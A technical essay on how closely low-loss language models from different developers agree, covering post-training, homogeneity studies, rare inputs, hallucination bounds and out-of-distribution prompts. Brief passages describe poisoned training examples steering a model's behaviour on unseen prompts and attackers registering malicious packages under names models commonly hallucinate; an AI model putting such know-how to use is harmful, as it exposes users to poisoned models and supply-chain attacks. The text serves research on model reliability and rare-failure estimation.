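Pythia models of different seeds and sizes share training data, but models from different developers usually do not, and even perfect models of different corpora can disagree. Suppose one corpus is 90% British English and 10% American, and the other is the reverse. In a context that gives no clue to the writer's dialect, a perfect model of the first corpus gives "colour" a probability of 0.9 and "color" 0.1, while a perfect model of the second does the opposite. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.8. Each model would have an excess loss of 1.76 nats in this context if tested on the other's corpus.

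A longer context can remove much of this difference. If a British writer would be a thousand times more likely than an American one to produce the text so far, the first model should assign a probability of 99.99% to the writer being British, and the second 99.1%. Their probabilities for "colour" then differ by less than one percentage point. Models trained on the same sources in different proportions can therefore disagree mainly near the start of a document. A longer context cannot remove the difference if one corpus lacks a source.

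Large training corpora overlap. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba models were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The paper also tested the effect of overlap by training pairs of small networks, including language models, and varying the fraction of training data each pair shared. Networks were more similar when they shared more data, and also when their tasks were more similar. The paper measured the similarity of internal representations, so the experiment does not show how much closer the output probabilities became.

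### Why post-training breaks the argument

Post-training, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This stage also minimises log loss, so the argument would apply to it with the example answers in place of ordinary text, but different developers choose different examples.

Later training stages often reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. These ratings don't determine how often each good answer should appear. If "time is a river" and "time is a weaver" earn the same reward, a model that always writes the first and a model that always writes the second are both optimal, and the TV between them is 1.

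Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the new model to the base model, there is again a single best distribution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

base model's probability × e^(reward/β)

Two models that reach this optimum agree if they started from the same base model and had the same rewards and β. A difference in any of the three can make them disagree. Low prediction loss before post-training therefore does not, in general, guarantee that chatbots will agree, although their answers often look similar.

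### How similar are chat models?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per request from each. They converted the responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared these by cosine similarity. For the 25 models in their main comparison, responses from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases to describe a phone case.

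Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, because any two metaphors about time share a subject and a form. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8, the threshold for strong similarity. The original response pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. We can't tell whether the models are unusually alike without human answers to the same requests.

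Counting how often an idea recurs gives clearer evidence for at least one request. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses included a river. For the same request, 90.2% of responses from 43 of the models in the earlier study included one. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

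The similarity is also much greater in content than in wording. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models using 25 measures, from embeddings to the use of lists. They scaled each measure so that 1 means two different models differ no more than two responses from the same model, and 0 means they differ as much as random responses to any request. For embeddings, the average distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 between random responses, which gives

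(0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.905

By this measure the models are nearly interchangeable, but the score was only 0.34 for overlapping word sequences, 0.12 for how responses open and 0.10 for how they close. Embeddings also matched human judgments poorly, with a correlation of 0.42 with ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched individual sentences.

These differences in wording are enough to identify a model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on responses from several models could tell them apart with high accuracy. Shuffling the words in each response hardly affected the results, so word choice must carry much of the signal. For chat models, even the first few tokens helped, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that models have distinctive openings.

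Answers to multiple-choice questions can be compared without judging style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. We would learn little from agreement on correct answers, because two accurate models must agree on most of those.

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
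|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. On Helm, their regression predicts an extra 13.5 percentage points of agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2.2 points.

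We would expect this if better models were approaching the same distribution of text, which includes people's common mistakes. But random guessing is a weak baseline here too, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mislabelled questions could also contribute, since two accurate models may agree on a correct answer that the answer key marks as wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its accuracy improves.

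The trend over time depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared models released between 2024 and 2026 in five families. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21, although their embeddings moved closer together.

### Shared data or shared post-training?

Evidence from metaphors suggests that much of the shared content comes from pretraining, when models learn to predict text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format "X is a Y" but left out the five test topics and the comparisons expected for them. The fine-tuned model still had a favourite comparison for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, while its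 metaphors for hope were more varied. Since the fine-tuning data did not contain these favourites, they probably came from the base model.

The researchers then added one example per topic. When the example used the comparison the model already used most, 48% to 92% of new metaphors repeated it, compared with only 1% to 12% when the example used the sixth most common comparison. The model did not adopt food metaphors such as "time is a sandwich" at all and kept writing about rivers.

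Fine-tuning can introduce a preference as well as amplify one. In Fortier and colleagues' results, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to make the model use it, which contradicts their conclusion that fine-tuning can only amplify existing preferences. A preference that pretraining already favours needs much less fine-tuning.

Post-training still affects how much a model's answers to the same question vary. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an experiment in which each model answered 200 questions ten times. Answers from a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion parameters fell into an average of 9.3 clusters per question, compared with 3.6 for its post-trained version. Smaller post-trained models from the Llama and Mistral families averaged 7.3 and 7.9 clusters, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model and how it was trained.

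Making two models more repetitive can make them more or less alike. Models A and B both rank "sofa" first for the sleeping cat, but when their words are sampled independently, they match only 36.5% of the time. Post-training that made each model always produce its top-ranked word would make them match every time, or never if their top-ranked words differed. This would explain how chat models can share the river metaphor but still open their replies differently. In the two post-training pipelines that Qiu and colleagues followed, such habits appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages strengthened some and weakened others.

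Shared pretraining data better explains the models' common ideas, and post-training their distinctive presentation, but the two causes are not fully separate. Developers sometimes fine-tune models on text from other chatbots, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this text may have spread phrases between models. Fortier and colleagues' repeated examples show that a handful of copies could be enough to spread a phrase. Without access to the companies' training data, researchers cannot tell how many of the shared phrases arose this way.

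## How much disagreement can rare inputs hide?

Two models can disagree badly on a small part of the text even when their average disagreement is bounded. Pythia models trained from different seeds disagree more on infrequent tokens than on frequent ones, and the bounds would permit much larger differences. Average loss constrains models only weakly when the context is rare, such as a page about a minor Welsh poet, or when a common context has a rare continuation, such as "The cat slept on the volcano".

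### Rare contexts

Take a set of contexts that makes up a share δ of the training distribution D, such as everything written in Welsh. The excess loss ε, averaged over the two models, is then a weighted average:

ε = δ × (average excess in the set) + (1 − δ) × (average excess elsewhere)

The last term is never negative, so the average excess in the set is at most ε/δ. It reaches that value if both models are perfect everywhere else. Substituting ε/δ into the pooled-model bound shows that the average TV in the set is at most √(1 − e^(−2ε/δ)). The table shows the results for ε = 0.05.

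| Share of D | Largest average excess in the set | Limit on average TV in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.99998 |

For a set with a 1% share, the bound is effectively no constraint. But 1% of the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 is 156 billion tokens, or about 1.6 million novels of 100,000 tokens each. Someone who uses a model only for Welsh would experience the disagreement in the Welsh set, however small the average disagreement over D.

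To see what the bound permits, suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. In every context in the set, each model gives a probability of 0.99 to a different wrong token and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over the remaining tokens. The correct token gets a probability of about one in ten million, so the excess loss is at most 16.1 nats. If both models have no excess loss elsewhere, the set can make up 0.31% of D before the overall excess reaches 0.05 nats. In a corpus the size of Llama 3's, that is 48 billion tokens.

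The models cannot do this everywhere, because each model's excess loss, averaged over all contexts, is at most ε. If a fraction f of contexts has an excess above t nats, those contexts contribute at least f × t to the average, so f is at most ε/t. With ε = 0.05, at most 5% of contexts can have an excess above 1 nat, and at most 0.5% can have one above 10 nats. If D consists of 100 equally common topics, then with the same ε both models can average 5 nats of excess on one topic only if they have no excess on the other 99.

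The same reasoning limits how often two models can disagree strongly. If their TV in some context is τ, their excess losses there must average at least −½ log(1 − τ²). At ε = 0.05, the TV can therefore exceed 0.5 in at most 35% of contexts, 0.9 in at most 6% and 0.99 in at most 2.6%. Most rare topics must be free of severe disagreement, but we can't tell which ones from the average loss.

### Rare continuations

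Even in a very common context, two models can give an unlikely token very different probabilities. To find what such an error costs, rewrite the KL divergence as

KL(D‖p) = Σ [ D log(D/p) + p − D ]

The added terms cancel in the sum because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. But they make every term in the brackets at least zero, by the inequality log z ≤ z − 1 used earlier. Each term can therefore count as one token's share of the excess loss. For a token with true probability d, to which the model gives probability p,

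cost = d log(d/p) + p − d

Suppose d is 0.0001. A model that makes the token ten times too likely has an extra loss of 0.00067 nats, and one that makes it ten times too unlikely has an extra loss of 0.00014 nats. The probabilities they give the token differ by a factor of 100, yet their combined extra loss is 0.00081 nats, and this token adds only about 0.001 to the TV between them. Even a model that gave the token a probability of e^−30, making it practically impossible, would have an extra loss of only 0.002 nats.

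Being wrong by a given factor raises the loss in proportion to the token's true probability d, so the loss constrains the ratio between two models' probabilities less for rarer tokens. The hundredfold disagreement adds 8.1 × d nats in total, or 0.000008 nats for a token with a true probability of one in a million. Here too, the limit on excess loss applies to all the errors together. If tokens with this error made up 5% of the true probability, they would add 0.4 nats.

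Someone who reads a single answer will rarely notice such errors. But in ten million visits to the same context, one of these models would write the token about 10,000 times and the other about 100 times. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling, so the token becomes rarer in both models, but the ratio between its two probabilities grows from 100 to about 10,000 if the models agree on the likely tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can turn unlikely events into eventual certainties. An output with a one-in-a-million chance per reply has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million replies, and a 99.995% chance in ten million.

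### What coverage records

Rare continuations also matter to developers who use Best-of-N, a method that samples N answers and keeps the best one. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure how often a model gives a good answer so little probability that N attempts are unlikely to produce it. Their coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of responses drawn from D to which the model gives at most 1/N of the true probability. Despite the name, a lower value is better. For example, if Cov_100 is 0.03, the model gives 3% of these responses at most 1/100 of their true probability.

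Excess loss is the average of log(D/p) over real responses, while the coverage profile describes its upper tail. Two models with the same average can have very different tails. Suppose every prompt has exactly one correct response. Model U assigns that response a probability of e^−5, or 0.7%, on every prompt. Model V assigns it probability 1 on 90% of prompts and e^−50 on the rest.

| | Model U | Model V |
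|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per response | 5 nats | 5 nats |
| Cov_100 | 100% | 10% |
| Cov_1000 | 0% | 10% |
| Prompts solved in one attempt | 0.7% | 90% |
| Prompts solved within 1,000 attempts | 99.9% | 90% |

In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from D fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage predicted the success of repeated sampling better than KL divergence did.

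A low excess loss does guarantee some coverage. By the cost formula, a response with true probability d that the model underrates by a factor of N or more costs at least d(log N − 1). Adding up these costs gives the bound that Chen and colleagues state:

Cov_N ≤ KL(D‖p) / (log N − 1)

With an excess loss of ε = 0.05 nats per token, a model can underrate at most 1.4% of real tokens by a factor of 100. Over a response of 100 tokens, the excess loss adds up to 5 nats. The bound on the fraction of real responses underrated by that factor is then above 1, so it does not limit how many there can be.

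Chen and colleagues prove that training on log loss can give much better coverage than this bound suggests. Suppose an outcome with a small probability does not occur in n training examples. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability 0, so the KL divergence is infinite. But coverage fails only on that outcome, and its true probability is probably no more than a few times 1/n, since it never occurred. In Chen and colleagues' graph task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the response, while coverage stayed about the same.

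Coverage depends on the true probabilities, so researchers generally cannot measure it directly on natural text. It also counts only responses that D produces. Model U assigns 0.7% probability to the correct response, and neither its coverage nor its loss depends on which false responses get the other 99.3%. Two models could therefore have identical coverage and loss but give entirely different false responses.

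### What one rare fact costs

Suppose D mentions a private person's birthday once in 15.6 trillion tokens. A model that gives the correct date probability 1 has zero loss there, while one that gives all 365 dates the same probability has a loss of log 365, or 5.9 nats. Averaged over all the text, the difference is about 4 × 10^−13 nats per token. A model that had learned none of a billion such birthdays would have a loss only 0.0004 nats higher than one that had learned them all. In the limited-data experiments of Kim, Kotha and colleagues, the loss varied by 0.008 nats from seed to seed. Two models could therefore have learned the birthdays of entirely different people with no visible difference in loss.

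Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to store any one rare fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' accuracy on questions about an entity strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mentioned it. Together, though, rare facts can affect the loss substantially. If one token in a hundred completed a fact of this kind, a model that knew none of these facts would have a loss 0.059 nats higher, which is most of the 0.075 nats that the newer Chinchilla formula predicts as Llama 3 405B's excess loss.

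### Why calibrated models invent facts

A model can learn an arbitrary fact only if its training data contain it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this to derive a minimum rate of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. The argument relies on Alan Turing's estimate, published by I. J. Good, of how much of a distribution a sample has missed. The estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

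For example, suppose a corpus contains 1,000 posts about what somebody ate for lunch, and 500 of them each state a fact that appears in no other post. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of such posts, so by this estimate about half of all future posts will state facts missing from the corpus. A fact with probability p appears exactly once in n posts with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over facts and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate, Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1). The expected total probability of the missing facts is Σ p(1 − p)^n, which is almost the same.

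The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. About half of new posts will state true facts that the corpus lacks.
2. A model that wrote only facts from the corpus would give them, on average, twice their true probability. It would therefore be miscalibrated, so a calibrated model must put about half of its probability on statements it has not seen.
3. Nothing in the corpus reveals which unseen statements are true, and false combinations of person, food and place vastly outnumber true ones.
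4. Nearly all of that half therefore goes to false statements.

In general, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training corpus, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are small when the corpus is large. Calibration here is measured on whole statements, not single tokens.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on log loss favours this kind of calibration. We can multiply the probability of every statement that the model rates above some threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Apart from its sign, the slope of the loss at s = 1 equals the gap between how often the model produces these statements and how often real text contains them. As with Braverman and colleagues' correction, the slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so the gap is zero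 too.

The paper also extends the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms lower this minimum to about 18% for a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues give a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the share of facts seen once, so this lower bound on errors is close to the best possible.

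A perfect predictor would invent nothing, since the argument assumes that D contains only true statements. The argument therefore shows that no method can reach the entropy from a finite corpus of arbitrary facts. Even the best possible guess at an unseen birthday has an average loss of 5.9 nats. The argument does not apply to facts that appear many times or to facts that follow rules, such as the results of arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications are listed in several places, so invented references probably have another cause, such as limited capacity.

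In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts and varied the share that appeared only once. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which helps explain why they hallucinated less often than the share alone would suggest.

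Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination by making models overconfident about their training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40%. Two developers who repeated different examples would presumably produce models that favour different facts.

### Would two models invent the same facts?

Two ideal models trained on the same corpus would both give each date a probability of 1/365 of being a stranger's birthday. The total variation distance (TV) between them would be zero, but their independently sampled answers would match only once in 365 tries on average. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation and got three wrong titles, but one answer from each isn't enough to tell how much the chatbots' probabilities differed.

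Real models may favor different answers when they guess, and loss does little to prevent this. Suppose that for unknown birthdays one model makes each date in the first half of the year three times as likely as each date in the second half, and another does the reverse. Each model's loss is then 0.14 nats higher per unknown birthday than with uniform guessing. The TV between them is 0.5, and under greedy decoding they would never output the same date. If one token in a thousand were an unknown birthday, average loss over all text would rise by only 0.00014 nats per token.

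*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Li tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity, including the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. For 400 questions at the fifth and sixth levels, Li measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Among pairs from different companies that both got at least ten of the same questions wrong, the average rate was 2% and the median was zero. Versions that appeared to share weights gave the same wrong answer 30% to 55% of the time.

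Li set the temperature to 0, so the mismatches came from the models' top choices, not random sampling. Different top choices do not imply a large TV, since hundreds of dates can be nearly tied. The measure also counts 1921 and 1922 as different answers, even though they are close. Some models matched more often than the low average. GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer on 38% of their 21 shared failures, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched several other companies' models 36% to 50% of the time. Li suggests that ERNIE's developers trained it heavily on text from other models. The work is a preprint by one author at a company, and many of its comparisons are based on few shared failures.

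Models overlap more in the software packages they invent. A package is a piece of reusable code that programmers install by name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five recent models nearly 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions in each model's answers referred to packages that did not exist. All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered malicious code under one of those names might reach users of several companies' models.

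*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined errors about packages for the programming language Rust and found more overlap in invented modules than in other kinds of invention. It suggests that gaps in training data cause the shared errors, while the other errors depend more on context. The table compares these results with those of an earlier package study by Spracklen and colleagues, which Churilov replicated, and with the multiple-choice results of Kim, Garg and colleagues.

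| Type of error | Overlap between models |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers to obscure questions (Li) | 2% of shared failures, for pairs from different companies |
| Invented package names (Spracklen and colleagues) | 19% of names came from more than one of 16 models |
| Invented Rust items other than modules | 25% came from more than one model |
| Invented Rust modules | 55% came from more than one model |
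| Wrong multiple-choice answers (Kim, Garg and colleagues) | 42% to 60% of shared failures |

These percentages measure different things, and testing more models increases the chance that at least two share a name. Still, we would expect this pattern if overlap depended on the number of plausible wrong answers. A museum could have opened in any of several hundred years, and its name doesn't indicate which. A package's name usually describes its purpose, so two models that have learned the same naming habits can make the same guess. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong options.

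Models seem to share gaps in their knowledge more than they make up the same answers. *HalluScore* (2026) found that many models hallucinate on the same difficult questions, with overlaps of 62% to 67% for pairs of models within the Claude, DeepSeek and Grok families. It compared which questions the models got wrong, not what they answered.

It is harder to establish whether models know different rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that the strongest models increasingly give the same answers to common factual questions, so it tests rare ones. Li's questions are not well suited to finding differences, because the selection removed those that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the sixth-level questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 20%, but part of that gap may come from refusals rather than missing knowledge,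 since newer Claude Opus models decline to answer more often.

*LLMpedia* (2026) had three models each write an encyclopedia, starting from the same subject and following links to new ones. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three. *LLMpedia* interprets the low overlap as a difference in knowledge, but each model also chose which links to follow, so a model may have known about subjects it didn't cover. External evidence confirmed 79% to 89% of statements about shared subjects, but only 65% to 79% when each model covered its own subjects. Many of the remaining statements were unverifiable rather than false.

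### Rare failures with high stakes

An average-case guarantee limits how badly a model does on average over some distribution of inputs, while a worst-case guarantee limits how badly it can do on any input. Low loss gives only an average-case guarantee, which is not enough if a single failure could cause irreversible harm. Suppose D never produces a certain harmful token, but a model gives it a probability of one in a million in every context. By the cost formula with d = 0, this adds only 0.000001 nats to the excess loss, yet the model would write the token about 1,000 times in a billion generated tokens. A second model that gave it a probability of one in a trillion would have almost the same loss and would probably never write it in that many. Failures confined to rare inputs are also hard to detect from the average loss, since an extra 16 nats in one context in a million raises it by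 only 0.000016 nats.

Drawing samples from the model does not solve this either. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when an output is much rarer than one in n, n samples will almost always contain none, whether its probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. Researchers have therefore begun developing methods that estimate such probabilities without waiting for the output to occur. The method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* divides a rare event into a series of stages, estimates the probability of reaching each stage from the previous one, and multiplies the results. It is meant for probabilities such as 10^−5 to 10^−9, for which ordinary sampling would take too much computation. In both papers the output is a single chosen token, so neither directly estimates the chance of a harmful answer that a model could word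 in many ways.

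## What does low loss imply for prompts unlike the training data?

Low loss implies nothing about a model's predictions after prompts that the training distribution D never produces. These prompts have zero weight in the cross-entropy loss, so changing the predictions after them in any way leaves the expected loss unchanged. Two models can therefore both have zero excess loss and still have a TV of 1 between their predictions after every such prompt.

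These prompts have no true answer under D. D's probability for token x after context c is the probability of c followed by x, divided by the probability of c. If c never occurs, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) illustrated the result with an artificial language in which every text consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb". The prompt "abaa" has an a after a b, so D never produces it, but a model could still balance the letters by adding two b's. Small transformers trained on the language in the ordinary way balanced 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 seeds. The researchers also trained two versions with an extra loss term, one using helpful examples of how to complete these prompts and the other using poisoned examples. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but balanced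 the letters at very different rates.

Almost any string has some chance of appearing in natural text, so the practical question is how strong the guarantee remains when prompts are much rarer in training than in use.

### Prompts that are rare in training

Let Q be the distribution of contexts in use, and suppose that no context is more than C times as common under Q as under D. Since the KL divergence in a context is never negative,

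average over Q of KL(D‖p) = Σ Q(c) KL(D‖p in c) ≤ C × Σ D(c) KL(D‖p in c) = C·ε

Changing the prompts can therefore multiply the average excess loss by at most C. Replacing ε with C·ε in the pooled-model bound gives an average TV distance between two models of at most √(1 − e^(−2Cε)) on the prompts in use.

Suppose C is 1,000 and both models have an excess loss of 0.05 nats per token. Their excess loss in use could be as high as 50 nats, and the bound on TV is almost 1. The table shows how small the excess loss must be for the bound to be useful.

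| Excess loss ε | Limit on TV at C = 1,000 | Largest C that keeps the limit at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.93 | 140 |
| 0.0001 | 0.43 | 1,400 |
| 0.00001 | 0.14 | 14,000 |

The first row is the excess loss that the newer Chinchilla formula predicts for Llama 3 405B. At that level, the bound is not very informative once some contexts are more than twice as common in use as in training.

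An ordinary prompt can reach a C of 1,000, because the ratio multiplies from token to token. If each token is twice as likely in use as in training, given the tokens before it, a ten-token context is 1,024 times as common in use as in training. Post-training on chat prompts does not restore the guarantee, because developers choose different target answers.

If a share s of the prompts in use are more than C times as common as in training, or never occur in training, the limit on average TV rises by at most s, because TV never exceeds 1. If all prompts in use come from a set that makes up a share δ of D, and they occur in the same relative proportions as in D, then C is 1/δ and the bound becomes the ε/δ limit for rare contexts.

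A model reaches the limit only if nearly all of its excess loss falls on the contexts that are over-represented in use. Reizinger and colleagues construct such a case for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. They start from a distribution that has this ability and swap the probabilities of the best answer and the runner-up, but only after certain long prompts made of such examples. If these probabilities were 0.9 and 0.05, each swap would add (0.9 − 0.05) × log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.5 nats, to the loss in that context. If one context in a million were changed this way, the average excess loss would rise by only 0.0000025 nats.

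These prompts become rarer as they get longer. Reizinger and colleagues use this to prove that, for any ε above zero, once the prompt contains enough examples, some model within ε of the original distribution answers it incorrectly. Their proof covers a simplified kind of training text, a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which unobserved states generate the words. It shows that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

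### Equal scores, different behaviour

Ordinary training can produce large differences of this kind. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples.

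On new examples from MNLI, the dataset used for fine-tuning, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. HANS is a test set built to expose shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. A model using this shortcut would wrongly say that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On sentence pairs of this type, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, so the best and worst copies must have given different answers to at least 66% of them. In each broad HANS category where the shortcuts give the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%.

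According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that used syntax and those that relied on shared words had ended training in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper distinguishes this from misleading training data. If the data rewarded a wrong rule, we would expect identically trained models to fail in the same way, so when they fail in different ways, the data has left their behaviour undetermined.

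To test the effect of pretraining, researchers pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. The rank correlation between these scores and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would hardly have helped on HANS. On other stress tests, the correlation ranged from about zero to 0.43 and was highest for sentences with added spelling errors.

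D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained models without fine-tuning on a benchmark of social stereotypes. The models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. The five models differed more in how often they chose a stereotyped completion than in how often they chose a sensible completion over a nonsensical one, which is closer to what pretraining rewards.

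The fine-tuned classifiers are wrong about 16% of the time, so they may be far from optimal. Artificial languages allow a stricter test because small networks can learn them almost perfectly. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained five architectures on the language of a's and b's described above. The simplest, a linear model, failed to learn the language. Its test loss was 2.553, and it balanced the letters after only 20% of ordinary prompts. The table gives averages over five seeds for the other four architectures.

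| Architecture | Test loss | Letters balanced, ordinary prompts | Letters balanced, impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 44% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 100% | 30% |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% |

Random letters would balance the impossible prompts 15% of the time. Results also varied between seeds of the same architecture, with standard deviations of 16 percentage points for the transformer and 25 for the xLSTM, so some of the gaps between architectures may be due to chance. The researchers report the lowest loss and the highest accuracy from each training run, which may come from different points in training. The gap between the transformer and the LSTM was small on a language with paired brackets, where they followed the remaining rule 98% and 100% of the time after impossible prompts.

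Five seeds are too few to show how training results are distributed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from 80 seeds per setting to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler word-order rule. The researchers then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. A score of 100% meant the model had learned the grammatical rule, and 0% meant it had learned the word-order rule.

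In one setting, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so a model from one group would disagree with a model from the other on every test sentence. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. The extra layers made each model more consistent, but also allowed two models to disagree completely.

Larger models can also agree more. Zhao and colleagues trained models of each size from 200 random seeds on addition problems up to length 35 and tested them at length 40. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed, but the share that succeeded grew with size. Single-layer models failed at length 40 despite perfect accuracy at the trained lengths.

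Training many large models from scratch is too expensive, so the researchers approximated it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They randomised the final layers 80 times and retrained each copy on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0% because they did not answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or above. The training losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth peak, with no sign of two groups. Because the training data included multiple-choice questions, this test shows that copies can differ on a small part of that data, not only outside it.

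### Tokens missing from the training text

A model's vocabulary can include tokens that never appear in its training text. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training by collecting frequent strings from a sample of text. If they train the model on different text, or filter out the pages where a string was common, the token for that string may go unused. Every prompt that contains the token has zero probability under D, but a user can still write such a prompt by typing the string.

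A transformer converts each input token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The prediction loss changes an input embedding only when its token occurs, so an unused token's embedding keeps its random starting values, which differ from seed to seed. Weight decay may shrink these values towards zero in every run, which would make the embeddings more alike, but the rest of each network would still not have been trained on them. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, training does change an unused token's embedding, but only to make the token less likely as an output.

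Low loss ensures that models rarely write an unused token, since any probability they give it adds to their excess loss, but low loss does not constrain what a model writes after reading one.

Tokens that occur only a few times are almost as unconstrained. Suppose a token appears ten times in 15.6 trillion tokens, and each appearance affects the predictions for the next 1,000 tokens. If a model had an extra loss of 16 nats at each of those 10,000 positions, its average loss would rise by only 0.00000001 nats. For someone whose prompts all contained the token, C would be at least 1.6 billion.

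Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents an automatic method for finding under-trained tokens in large language models. The loss leaves a model's behaviour on these tokens undetermined, but measuring how much two models differ on them would still require comparing their outputs.

### Why models might still agree

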